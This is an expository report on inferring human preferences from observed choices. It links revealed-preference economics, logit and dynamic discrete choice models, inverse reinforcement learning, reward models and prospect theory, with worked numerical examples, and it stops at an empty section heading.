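# Inferring human preferences from observed choices: behavioural economics models and generative models of behaviour

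## What does it take to infer a preference from a choice?

People's choices are evidence of what they want. Someone who buys tea when coffee costs the same probably prefers tea. Economists have used such inferences since the 1930s to estimate demand and to judge whether a tax or subsidy leaves people better off. AI researchers make the same inference when they want a machine to act on a person's wishes but can't specify those wishes in code. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that they separately developed much the same mathematics.

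Choices are imperfect evidence of preferences, because people also act out of habit, give in to temptation, overlook some of the options, or rely on false beliefs. To infer a preference from a choice, an analyst has to assume something about how the person's preference led to that choice.

### An office worker and two snacks

Take an invented office worker whose employer gives her one free snack a week, either fruit or cake. In some weeks she has to order it a week ahead. In other weeks she picks it from a trolley when the trolley arrives. Over several years her choices come out like this:

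| When she chooses | Fruit | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | 80% | 20% |
| When the trolley arrives | 40% | 60% |

Suppose someone orders fruit for next week, then chooses cake when the day comes. She may prefer fruit but give in when the cake is in front of her. She may prefer cake but have ordered fruit because a colleague reads the order forms. She may prefer fruit when planning ahead and cake when she is hungry, in which case neither choice is a mistake. Or she may have underestimated how hungry she would be.

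The numbers are made up, but real office workers behave in a similar way. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person first chose a snack for the following week from fruit, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. A week later, the experimenters let everyone choose again. About half had chosen fruit in advance. Of those, between 62% and 82% now took an unhealthy snack, depending on which of four groups they were in. In each group, at most 8% of those who had first chosen an unhealthy snack switched to fruit.

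The groups differed in hunger because some people made both choices just after lunch, some made both late in the afternoon, and some made one at each time. In advance, 74% of the first group picked fruit, compared with 22% of the second. Read and van Leeuwen doubt that people switched because they had failed to foresee their appetite. Those who were hungry both times could predict their appetite from how they felt when ordering, yet nine of the eleven who ordered fruit still changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen's explanation is that people ask for more self-control from their future selves than they will exercise now. Behavioural economists would model this as present bias, an extra weight on whatever comes immediately. Present bias plausibly explains the switch, but it does not settle which snack any of these people preferred.

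### The terms

- *Choice data* are records of the options a person had, the situation she was in and what she picked.
- A *preference* is a person's ranking of options by how much she wants or values them. It may differ from what she chooses.
- *Utility* is a number for each option or outcome that represents a preference. AI researchers call it *reward*.
- A *belief* is what she takes to be true about the options and their consequences, for example that the cake is fresh.
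- The *choice rule* is the process that turns preferences and beliefs into choices, with all its errors. "Take the best option" is a choice rule, and so is "take the best option unless there is cake in sight".
- A *policy* is the full pattern of what she does, or how likely each action is, in every situation. The word has this sense in AI research; economists mostly use it for government measures.

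*Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023) sets out what economists commit themselves to when they use the term "preference". Unlike a wish, a preference is comparative, meaning that it ranks one option against another. It is also total, meaning that it reflects everything that bears on the choice, including moral commitments. Economists usually add that the ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles. Under those conditions, plus some technical ones, a utility function can represent the ranking, and only the order of the numbers matters. Utilities of 3 for fruit and 2 for cake describe the same ranking as 300 and 2.

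Preferring something is also different from benefiting from it. In Hausman's example, Abigail wants the Republicans to win the Senate although she knows the result won't affect her own interests.

Economists' usage is stricter than the definition in the list in one respect, because they assume that people take the highest-ranked option they believe they can get. Under this assumption, the office worker prefers cake whenever she takes it, and temptation becomes part of her preference. To say that she took the cake by mistake, we have to relax the assumption and put the temptation in the choice rule. Hausman grants that the economists' assumptions are idealisations and that real people violate all of them.

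Some economists go further and hold that a preference is just a pattern in choices. This view, revealed preference theory, grew out of Paul Samuelson's attempt in 1938 to rid economics of unobservable utilities. It appeals to economists because choices are their main evidence, and a preference defined this way needs no further inference. For the office worker, the table would then be the whole answer. Beck (2024) argues against this view in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* with the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado. An economist who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict badly what she chooses to eat next. Sam's choice reflects a preference only in combination with what she believed.

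### One offer, several possible motives

*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes a case where false beliefs are harder to spot than Sam's. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

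Manski supposes that proposers have one of two utility functions. One kind wants as much money as possible for herself. The other cares equally about both players' payoffs (formally, she maximises their product). Each kind may hold one of three beliefs about how the responder will react. With $12 to divide, they offer the following amounts:

| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Wants the most for herself | Cares equally about both |
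|---|---|---|
| Rises from one half to certainty as the offer goes from $0 to $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from zero to certainty as the offer goes from $0 to $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from zero to certainty as the offer goes from $0 to $12 | $6 | $8 |

The selfish proposer in the bottom row shows how this happens. If she offers *c* dollars, she has a *c*/12 chance of keeping 12 − *c* dollars. Her expected gain, (12 − *c*)*c*/12, is largest at *c* = 6, so she offers an even split out of self-interest. Four of the six types make this offer, two selfish and two fair-minded, so we can't tell from a $6 offer whether the proposer is selfish or fair-minded.

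Rawat and Rust write the general relation as π = *f*(β, *r*, *p*), where π is the person's policy, β is the weight she puts on the future, *r* is the reward, and *p* represents her beliefs about what each action leads to. The function *f* is the choice rule, which in the work they survey is to maximise expected reward. Inferring a preference means inverting *f* to recover the reward from the observed policy. An analyst who is wrong about the beliefs or about *f* will usually infer the wrong reward, even from a flawless record of behaviour.

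### Three uses of choice data

The least demanding use is to predict the next choice when nothing has changed. The caterer who loads the trolley needs to know only that the office worker takes cake 60% of the time, not why. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate this with a policymaker who sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella, for which a forecast of rain is enough. A second policymaker, who faces a drought and is considering paying for a rain dance, has to know whether dancing causes rain.

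Predicting choices in a changed situation is more like the rain dance. Suppose the caterer makes the order forms private. If the worker orders fruit to impress a colleague, her orders will shift towards cake, but if she orders it to restrain herself, they should not change. The existing records contain no week with private forms, so the forecast depends on why she orders fruit.

Rawat and Rust describe a real case of the same difficulty. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then simulated the car market under other rates. In the simulation, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol made most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The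 forecast relies on the estimated preferences still applying under the new taxes. Where a government has already tried many different rates, a model that summarises behaviour without estimating preferences can sometimes forecast the effects of a tax change.

The remaining use of an inferred preference is to say what is good for the person by her own standards, not a dietician's. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner likes Doritos but keeps only small bags, because she finishes whatever is in front of her. When she eats them, the pantry orders larger bags, and then more of them. It predicts what she will eat very well, but she ends up eating more Doritos than she wants to.

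Kleinberg and Mullainathan call inferring preferences from choices an inversion problem and compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires the physics of sound in water. Converting a choice into a preference requires psychology in the same way. The problem also arises when temptation plays no part. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and an algorithm that learns to predict their diagnoses will also learn the errors they make when tired.

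An audit of Facebook provides evidence from a working system. In the United States, the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, and in India it did the same to posts by Muslim friends of Hindu users. When asked directly, users valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show this pattern. This is good evidence that clicks and considered answers differ, but it shows that the feed gave people something they did not want only if we trust the answers over the clicks. Even a correctly inferred preference may not be enough for this third use, since people like Abigail prefer things that do not benefit them.

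### Identification

A shortage of data is one of two reasons an analyst can fail to learn a preference. Suppose she has ten records from the trolley, and the worker chose cake in six of them. The worker's true rate of choosing cake could easily be 40% or 80%. With ten thousand records, she could estimate it precisely.

Suppose there are enough records to make every percentage in the snack table exact. Those percentages could come from the worker who prefers fruit and gives in at the trolley, or from the worker who prefers cake and orders fruit for show. More records of the same kind would only repeat the same percentages. This is a failure of identification. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks what one could know from unlimited data of the type one has. The data identify an unknown quantity if, given the model, only one value of it fits that knowledge. This question comes before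 estimation, because no statistical method can reliably find a value that the data do not single out.

The snack table contains only two independent numbers, 80% and 40%, since the cake column follows from the fruit column. A model with three unknowns, namely how much she prefers fruit to cake, how much seeing the cake tempts her and how much she wants to look healthy, can fit the table with many combinations of values. Dropping one unknown may make the answer unique, but the table doesn't show which one to drop. Observing her in every situation she ever meets wouldn't help either, because different rewards can produce exactly the same policy, as Rawat and Rust explain.

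A different kind of data, or an assumption, can help. Manski proposes asking people for their beliefs, as probabilities, and combining the answers with their choices. In the ultimatum game this would separate most of the types, though a selfish and a fair-minded proposer who share the middle belief would still both offer $6. Koşar and O'Dea describe a fast-growing literature that uses such data on expectations. Researchers still need assumptions, however. Lewbel points out that identification requires a model even in a pure experiment, because someone has to assume how the data came about.

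### Models with and without preferences

Researchers use two families of models to analyse choice data. In the first, the analyst builds a model with explicit utilities, beliefs and a choice rule, then searches for the utilities that best account for the choices. Economists call this structural estimation. The AI version, for sequences of actions, is called inverse reinforcement learning.

Models in the second family map a description of the situation directly to a probability for each choice. A neural network can learn to do this from past choices alone, without any variable that represents what the person wants. Rawat and Rust group imitation learning, in which an AI system learns to copy what people do, with the "reduced-form" models of economics. This report calls the learned versions *behaviour predictors*.

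*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) draws a related distinction between forward models, which predict what people will do, and inverse models, which infer people's beliefs and goals from what they did. A model that contains preferences can be used for both purposes, while one that only predicts behaviour can be used only as a forward model.

The word "generative" applies across the families. A generative model of behaviour gives a probability to each possible choice in a situation, so it can simulate a person by drawing choices at random with those probabilities. The model can be a neural network that returns "fruit, 80%" or a probabilistic program, which is computer code with random steps. Such a program might draw a preference, draw a belief, apply a choice rule and return a snack. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a method of this second type,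 Bayesian inverse planning, which specifies how goals and beliefs drive actions and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goals and beliefs from the actions. *MindZero* (2026) applies the same idea to assistants that must infer a user's goals as the user acts, and notes that the exact calculation can be intractable because there is no limit to the number of possible goals.

Including explicit preferences in a model is not enough to determine what the office worker prefers. Suppose a program starts by assigning a probability of one half to each of two hypotheses: that she prefers fruit and gives in, and that she prefers cake and orders fruit for show. Suppose also that both hypotheses imply the percentages in the table. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they give to each new choice. Because that ratio is always 1, the probability that she prefers fruit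 stays at one half, however many snacks the program observes.

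## What can be recovered if people are assumed to choose rationally?

If people always choose the best option available to them, the analyst doesn't have to allow for errors and only has to find their ranking of the options.

In 1938, Samuelson proposed inferring a person's preference ranking from her purchases. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she must like the first more, because she could have bought the other and spent the change on something extra. This last step assumes that she always wants more of something.

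### Testing purchases for consistency

Suppose a shopper makes two trips to a fruit stall. On the first, apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she buys one apple and two pears. On the second, the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear.

| | Cost of 1 apple, 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples, 1 pear |
|---|---|---|
| First trip | $5 (bought) | $4 |
| Second trip | $4 | $5 (bought) |

Her first purchase reveals that she strictly prefers the pear-heavy basket, and her second reveals the opposite. No single ranking accounts for both.

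Contradictions can also run through several purchases, with A revealed preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out every such cycle in which at least one of the comparisons is strict. Anyone who maximises a fixed utility function and always wants more must satisfy it. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a short proof that for any finite list of purchases the following are equivalent:

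- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function under which every purchase was the best the buyer could afford. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.)
- For each trip *t* there is a number *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every other trip *s*, *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ*d*, where *d* is how much more basket *s* would have cost than basket *t* at the prices of trip *t*.

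Here *u*ₜ is the utility of the basket bought on trip *t*, and λₜ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to the buyer that day. For the fruit shopper, *d* is −1 on both trips, so the inequalities are *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible if both λs are positive. With hundreds of purchases, a computer can check the inequalities by linear programming.

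When the inequalities have a solution, Afriat's method turns it into a utility function. The utility of any basket *x* is the smallest value, over all trips, of *u*ₜ + λₜ(cost of *x* at that trip's prices − amount spent on that trip). But there is usually more than one solution. Suppose the shopper had bought more of whichever fruit was cheaper, so that she spent $4 each time and the other basket would have cost $5. She now passes the test. With both λs equal to 1, the inequalities require only that *u*₁ and *u*₂ differ by no more than 1. Setting them equal gives a utility function in which she likes the baskets equally, and setting either one higher by half a point gives one in which she prefers that basket. All three functions fit her purchases perfectly. She never bought either basket when she could afford the other, so we can't tell from her purchases which she prefers, though trips at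 other prices might show it.

The theorem also depends on the assumption that people prefer more to less. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without it, any record of choices would fit a person who is indifferent between all baskets.

Passing GARP is often weak evidence of rationality. If the shopper had split $5 at random between apples and pears on each trip, she would have passed eight times in nine. The test is even weaker with more kinds of goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets in which 82% of all possible pairs of choices pass when there are two goods, and about 95% when there are three. They prove that for a fixed number of purchases the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added, provided relative prices keep varying. To fail, a buyer must at some point have concentrated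 her spending on goods that were relatively cheap at another trip's prices, and very few ways to divide money among hundreds of goods are that lopsided. So even if a supermarket's scanner data pass, we may learn little about its customers.

Violating GARP does not always show a mistake. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a buyer who can only buy whole units and takes the $3 item when an equally good one costs $2. If the prices swap and she again takes the $3 item, she violates GARP, but she has lost nothing if the spare dollar buys nothing she wants.

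### How inconsistent is a buyer?

Afriat later proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure the size of a violation. To calculate it, we multiply what the buyer spent on each trip by a fraction *e*, and count a basket as rejected only if it would have fitted within that smaller budget. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear.

The fruit shopper spent $5 when the rejected basket cost $4. Both strict comparisons hold as long as 5*e* is greater than 4. At *e* = 0.8 the two sides are equal and neither comparison is strict, so her index is 0.8.

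Many empirical papers would describe her as having wasted 20% of her income. This is partly reasonable in her case, because she could have bought the same baskets for $8 instead of $10 by swapping the trips on which she bought them. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, shows that the match between the index and the possible saving is a coincidence by constructing a buyer whose index is also 0.8 but who could have saved 35% by swapping. He also questions the benchmark for this waste, which can't be utility because no utility function fits the purchases. He accepts the narrower reading that, for some utility function, the buyer could never have done better while spending 20% less. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index on similar grounds.

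Even on that reading, the index is a poor guide to how stable someone's preferences are. In another of Echenique's examples, Alice follows one set of preferences in nine periods out of ten while Bob switches every period, and both score 0.8. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if one of the comparisons holds with exact equality. A score of 0.8 also does not show which of the fruit shopper's purchases, if either, was the mistake.

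### Choices that vary

The office worker from the previous section orders fruit in 80% of weeks from a menu that never changes. With a fixed, strict ranking she would order it every week or never. Economists account for this variation with a random utility model, in which option *k* is worth *v*ₖ + εₖ. The value *v*ₖ is stable, while the random shock εₖ changes from one occasion to the next, perhaps with her mood. She sees the shocks and always takes the option with the highest total. An analyst who cannot see the shocks can only predict how often she takes each option.

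The prediction depends on how the shocks are distributed. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, under which the probability that a shock falls below *x* is exp(−e^(−*x*)). If the shocks are also independent, the choice probabilities have a simple formula. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the derivation. Option *k* wins with a total of *x* if its own total is *x* and all the others fall below *x*. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second gives

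e^(*v*ₖ) · e^(−*x*) · exp(−*S*e^(−*x*)), where *S* = Σᵢ e^(*v*ᵢ).

Integrating over all values of *x* leaves e^(*v*ₖ)/*S*. If the shocks are σ times as large, the utilities have to be divided by σ:

P(*k*) = exp(*v*ₖ/σ) / Σᵢ exp(*v*ᵢ/σ)

This is the logit formula, which AI researchers call softmax. It makes utilities easy to calculate from choice frequencies, because the log-odds of *a* against *b*, log(P(*a*)/P(*b*)), equal (*v*ₐ − *v*ᵦ)/σ.

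That expression doesn't determine the absolute level of utility, because adding the same constant to every utility leaves it unchanged. Multiplying every utility and σ by ten also leaves it unchanged, so utility can be measured only in units of the noise, and analysts usually set σ to 1. Someone who picks fruit 99% of the time may like it much more than cake, or she may like it slightly more and have very steady moods.

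Logit still yields more than a ranking. In the previous section, utilities of 3 and 2 were interchangeable with 300 and 2. Here, with σ at 1, the first pair means that she picks fruit 73% of the time, and the second means that she practically always does. This information about strength of preference comes from the assumed shape of the shocks, which analysts chose largely for convenience. Rawat and Rust note that normally distributed shocks give no such formula and take much more computation.

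AI researchers often use the same formula under the name Boltzmann rationality, and treat the randomness as error. Choice frequencies alone can't distinguish this interpretation from the economist's. In the random utility model, the worker's occasional cake was the best choice that day, whereas under Boltzmann rationality it may have been a mistake.

### Other options on the menu

In a logit model, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the psychologist Duncan Luce took it as an axiom in 1959. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* works through the standard counterexample, in which commuters are evenly split between a car and a bus. If half the buses are painted red and half blue, and we treat the two colours as separate options, the model predicts that the car's share will fall from one half to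 one third, even though the paint would not make anyone stop driving.

Assuming independent shocks can also reverse an inferred preference. At the trolley, the worker takes fruit 40% of the time and cake 60%, so logit gives cake the higher utility. Suppose the caterer then splits the cake into two identical options, labelled "vanilla" and "plain", and she still takes fruit 40% of the time but each cake 30%. Logit now gives fruit a higher utility than either cake, although her preferences haven't changed. The shocks are not independent, because a craving for cake raises the appeal of both cakes at once. Hausman and Wise (1978) called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*. They proposed a model in which shocks can be correlated across options.

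### Comparisons of two options

With only two options, the logit formula reduces to

P(*a* over *b*) = e^(*r*ₐ) / (e^(*r*ₐ) + e^(*r*ᵦ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

where *r* is utility in units of the noise. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each competitor a strength and makes its chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths. Setting strength equal to e^*r* gives the formula above.

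AI developers use this formula to train reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then adjusts the scores until the formula gives a high probability to the picks that people made. A reward model is therefore a random utility model with a neural network in place of *v*, and it has the same gaps. If we add ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt, no predicted comparison changes, so we cannot tell from the comparisons whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another.

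McFadden (1976) remarks in the survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* that researchers can use, or misuse, the logit formula without any theory of choice. A reward model's scores represent what the raters preferred only if they chose according to their preferences. If they tended to pick the longer answer without reading to the end, the scores would reflect that too.

### Sequences of choices

Many choices matter mostly for what they lead to. For example, a man may decide each day whether to go to the gym. To infer what he wants, we need to account for the value he expects from being fit later.

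In the standard model, he is in some state *s* each day (fit or unfit), takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and moves to a new state *s*′ with a probability that depends on what he did. He multiplies rewards one day ahead by a discount factor β between 0 and 1, rewards two days ahead by β², and so on. John Rust extended random utility to this setting in 1987, in a study of when a bus company replaced its engines. Economists call the result dynamic discrete choice. With a Gumbel shock added to each action each day, three equations describe it:

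*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β E[*V*(*s*′)]

*V*(*s*) = σ log Σₐ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/σ)

π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/σ) / Σᵦ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/σ)

*Q* is the long-run value of an action, which is its reward now plus the discounted average value of the state it leads to. *V* is the value of being in a state before the day's shocks are known. The last equation is the logit formula with *Q* in place of utility. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the soft Bellman equation. It is called "soft" because it replaces the largest *Q* in the ordinary Bellman equation with a logarithm of a sum. With two equally good actions and σ = 1, *V* exceeds either *Q* by log 2, or about 0.69, because he can take whichever action has the larger shock that day.

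AI researchers reached the same equations from a different starting point. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the person chooses a probability for each action and, instead of being affected by hidden shocks, receives a bonus proportional to the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Maximising expected reward plus this bonus also leads to the logit formula. Kang proves that when the bonus has the same scale as the shocks, the two models imply the same *Q*, the same policy and the same distribution of behaviour, so no record of states and actions could distinguish them. Rawat and Rust find the bonus psychologically odd, since it is unclear why anyone would care how random their own behaviour is. They mention a third derivation of the formula, for one-shot choices, which assumes that learning about the options reduces a person's reward.

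Rust's method estimates the reward by starting with a guess, solving the soft Bellman equation, computing how probable the observed actions would be, and repeating with a better guess. Solving the equation repeatedly is slow when there are many states. Later methods estimate the policy directly from the data first, or approximate *Q* with a neural network.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose going to the gym makes the man fit the next day and staying on the sofa makes him unfit. Set β to 0.9 and σ to 1, and compare two possible reward functions:

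| | Gym | Sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A, on a day he is fit | 5 | 10 |
| Reward A, on a day he is unfit | −5 | 0 |
| Reward B, on a day he is fit | 4 | 0 |
| Reward B, on a day he is unfit | 4 | 0 |

Under A, he dislikes the gym (−5 points) but goes because being fit is worth 10 points a day. Under B, he enjoys the gym and doesn't care about being fit. Both predict that he goes on 98% of days.

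This is a case of a general result, known in AI as reward shaping. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and define a new reward

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β E[Φ(*s*′)].

In the example, Φ is −10 when he is fit and 0 when he is not. To prove that behaviour stays the same, we try *Q* + Φ(*s*) as the new long-run value. If every *Q* in a state goes up by Φ(*s*), then so does *V*(*s*), because adding a constant inside the exponentials adds the same constant to the logarithm of their sum. The new reward plus the discounted new future is then

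*r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β E[Φ(*s*′)] + β E[*V*(*s*′) + Φ(*s*′)].

The terms in Φ(*s*′) cancel and leave *Q*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*), as required. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so it must be *Q*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*). In each state, Φ(*s*) is the same for every action, so it cancels from the logit formula and the policy does not change. Over a lifetime, the added terms sum to the potential of the starting state, whatever the person does. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing that, when β and the transition probabilities are known, two rewards that produce the same policy must differ by a potential.

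The difference between A and B matters as soon as his situation changes. If the gym's equipment breaks and sessions no longer make him fit, he goes on fewer than 1% of days under A but still goes on 98% of days under B.

Economists usually deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in every state, for example at zero. Kang describes this as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", and they are right when the model is used to predict what happens in a changed situation. Setting the sofa's reward to zero on every day selects reward B. If his true reward is A, the model fits his observed behaviour perfectly but badly mispredicts what he does when the gym is broken.

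*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that every reward that fits the observed choices gives the same difference in value between two policies, as long as the consequences of actions don't change. If they do change, we need more evidence. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that we can identify rewards up to a constant if we watch the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. In our example, watching the man after the equipment breaks would let us tell A from B.

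### How much the future counts

So far we have taken the discount factor β as given. Suppose instead that we know being fit is worth 10 points a day, but not β or how much he dislikes the gym. Going today brings him 10β points of discounted fitness tomorrow and costs him *c* points now. His 98% attendance implies a net advantage of 4, so 10β − *c* = 4. If β is 0.9, the gym costs him 5 points. If β is 0.5, it costs him 1. We therefore can't tell from his attendance whether he is patient and hates the gym or is impatient and barely minds it. This is why van der Laan and colleagues, like most of the field, treat β as known.

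To estimate β instead, we need something that changes the future consequences of an action without changing its reward today. Suppose that on days when the instructor is away, a session is half as likely to make him fit, and he goes on 38% of those days. The log-odds of going are then −0.5, so 5β − *c* = −0.5. Together with the first equation, this gives β = 0.9 and *c* = 5. The answer depends on our assumption that sessions are equally unpleasant with or without the instructor. Rawat and Rust report that Abbring and Daljord proved that β is identifiable under restrictions on rewards and the assumption that people's beliefs about consequences are accurate.

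That last assumption, called rational expectations, is standard, and the gym calculation relies on it too. Occasionally, researchers can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game and used their choice of serve direction to infer their beliefs about their chances.

### Google Maps

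Despite these gaps in identification, the methods can work on narrower tasks. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what travellers look for in a route. They fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, capturing how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24% worldwide.

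The method suits route choice well because the destination is known, it is clear where each turn leads, and the system mostly recommends routes on the roads it learned from. It matters little whether someone avoids a hill because he dislikes climbing or because he likes the café on the flat road, as long as the café stays where it is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who mainly want to understand the world, with reinforcement learning researchers, who mainly want to act in it. An inferred reward can be good enough to act on even if it leaves open what people want.

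### Applying logit to the snacks

The office worker's snack choices are one-shot, so the basic logit formula applies. Her log-odds of choosing fruit, which equal the utility of fruit minus that of cake in units of the noise, depend on which records we use:

| Records | Share choosing fruit | Log-odds of fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Orders made a week ahead | 80% | 1.39 |
| Choices at the trolley | 40% | −0.41 |
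| Equal numbers of each | 60% | 0.41 |

An analyst with only the advance orders would conclude that she clearly prefers fruit, and one with only the trolley records would conclude that she prefers cake. With a mixture, the answer depends on how often the caterer used order forms. If a quarter of the records are advance orders, fruit comes to exactly 50% and she appears indifferent.

If we let her utilities depend on when she chooses, the model would fit both rows exactly, but it would give her a different preference in each situation and treat both as correct. We need a different choice rule, such as one with present bias, to count either as a mistake.

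## How do behavioural economists separate preferences from errors?

Behavioural economists start from a rational choice rule and add a specific bias, with a parameter for its strength. At one value of the parameter, the rule is rational again. They then estimate this parameter and the utilities together, usually by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable.

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, shows what a rational rule leaves out, using the example of bets. Under expected utility theory, a person multiplies the utility of each prize by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a bet pays *z*ᵢ dollars with probability *p*ᵢ, and the utility of *z* dollars is *z*^α. The bet is then as good to her as a sure payment of

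(Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *z*ᵢ^α)^(1/α)

The number α describes a person's attitude to risk. At α = 1 they value a bet at its average payout, and below 1 they will accept a smaller guaranteed amount to avoid the risk. Liang points out that this rule does not account for people who misperceive probabilities or treat losses differently from gains. If people do either, an estimate of α will mix their errors with their aversion to risk.

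### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between bets and sure amounts of money. From these choices they worked out each bet's cash value, the sure amount that a student found as good as the bet. The table shows the median cash values for bets that pay $100 or nothing, next to what two models predict:

| Chance of winning $100 | Median cash value | Expected utility, α = 0.68 | Prospect theory |
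|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | $1 | $10 |
| 25% | $25 | $13 | $25 |
| 50% | $36 | $36 | $37 |
| 75% | $52 | $65 | $53 |
| 95% | $78 | $93 | $77 |

No single value of α fits both rows. An α of 0.68 matches the even bet but makes the 5% chance almost worthless. To match the $14, α would have to be about 1.5, which describes someone who likes risk.

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky first proposed in 1979, replaces utility with a value function *v* and probability with a weighting function *w*:

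*v*(*x*) = *x*^α for gains, and −λ(−*x*)^α for losses

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here *x* is a change from a reference point, usually what the person has now. The number λ measures loss aversion, and at λ = 2 a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The number γ measures how much the person distorts probabilities, with no distortion at γ = 1. A bet that wins *G* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *L* has the value *w*(*p*)*v*(*G*) + *w*(1 − *p*)*v*(−*L*), where *w* has a separate γ for losses.

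Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers for each student. The median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.13 and a 95% chance gets 0.79, which produces the last column of the table. The students therefore took risks for unlikely gains and avoided them for likely ones. The pattern reversed for losses, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four tendencies.

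When a bet has several prizes, the 1992 version weights cumulative probabilities. Suppose a die pays $2 for a roll of 2, $4 for a 4, $6 for a 6, and nothing otherwise. The weight on the $4 prize is *w*(1/3) − *w*(1/6), the weighted chance of winning at least $4 minus the weighted chance of winning more. The 1979 version transformed each probability separately, so it could rank one bet above another that was at least as good in every respect.

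Researchers need several kinds of bet to estimate all of these numbers, because bets with a single prize cannot separate α from the weighting function. If a chance *p* of winning *x* has the cash value *k*, then *k*^α = *w*(*p*)*x*^α, so *w*(*p*) = (*k*/*x*)^α, and for any α there are weights that fit. Bets with two prizes help to separate them. The students valued an even chance of $50 or $100 at $71. If value were proportional to money, the weight for an even chance would be 0.42 based on this answer, but 0.36 based on the $36 in the table for an even chance of $100. Both answers give a weight of about 0.44 if α is about 0.8.

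Loss aversion shows up only in bets that mix gains with losses. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study wanted a $202 gain to accept an even chance of losing $100. The reference point also matters. In another even bet, students wanted the gain to be $62 larger to make up for a loss that was $30 larger. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to every amount, so that nobody could lose money, students wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30. If only final wealth mattered, such a small shift should have made almost no difference.

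The estimates are less exact than they look. With the four medians, the formula predicts that a person would want $274 to risk losing $100, but students asked for $202. Tversky and Kahneman call estimating such a model "problematic" because a poor fit may come from the theory or from the particular curves. They also had no formal theory of how people choose a reference point. An analyst who picks the wrong one will classify some gains as losses and misjudge λ.

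### Two readings of a refused bet

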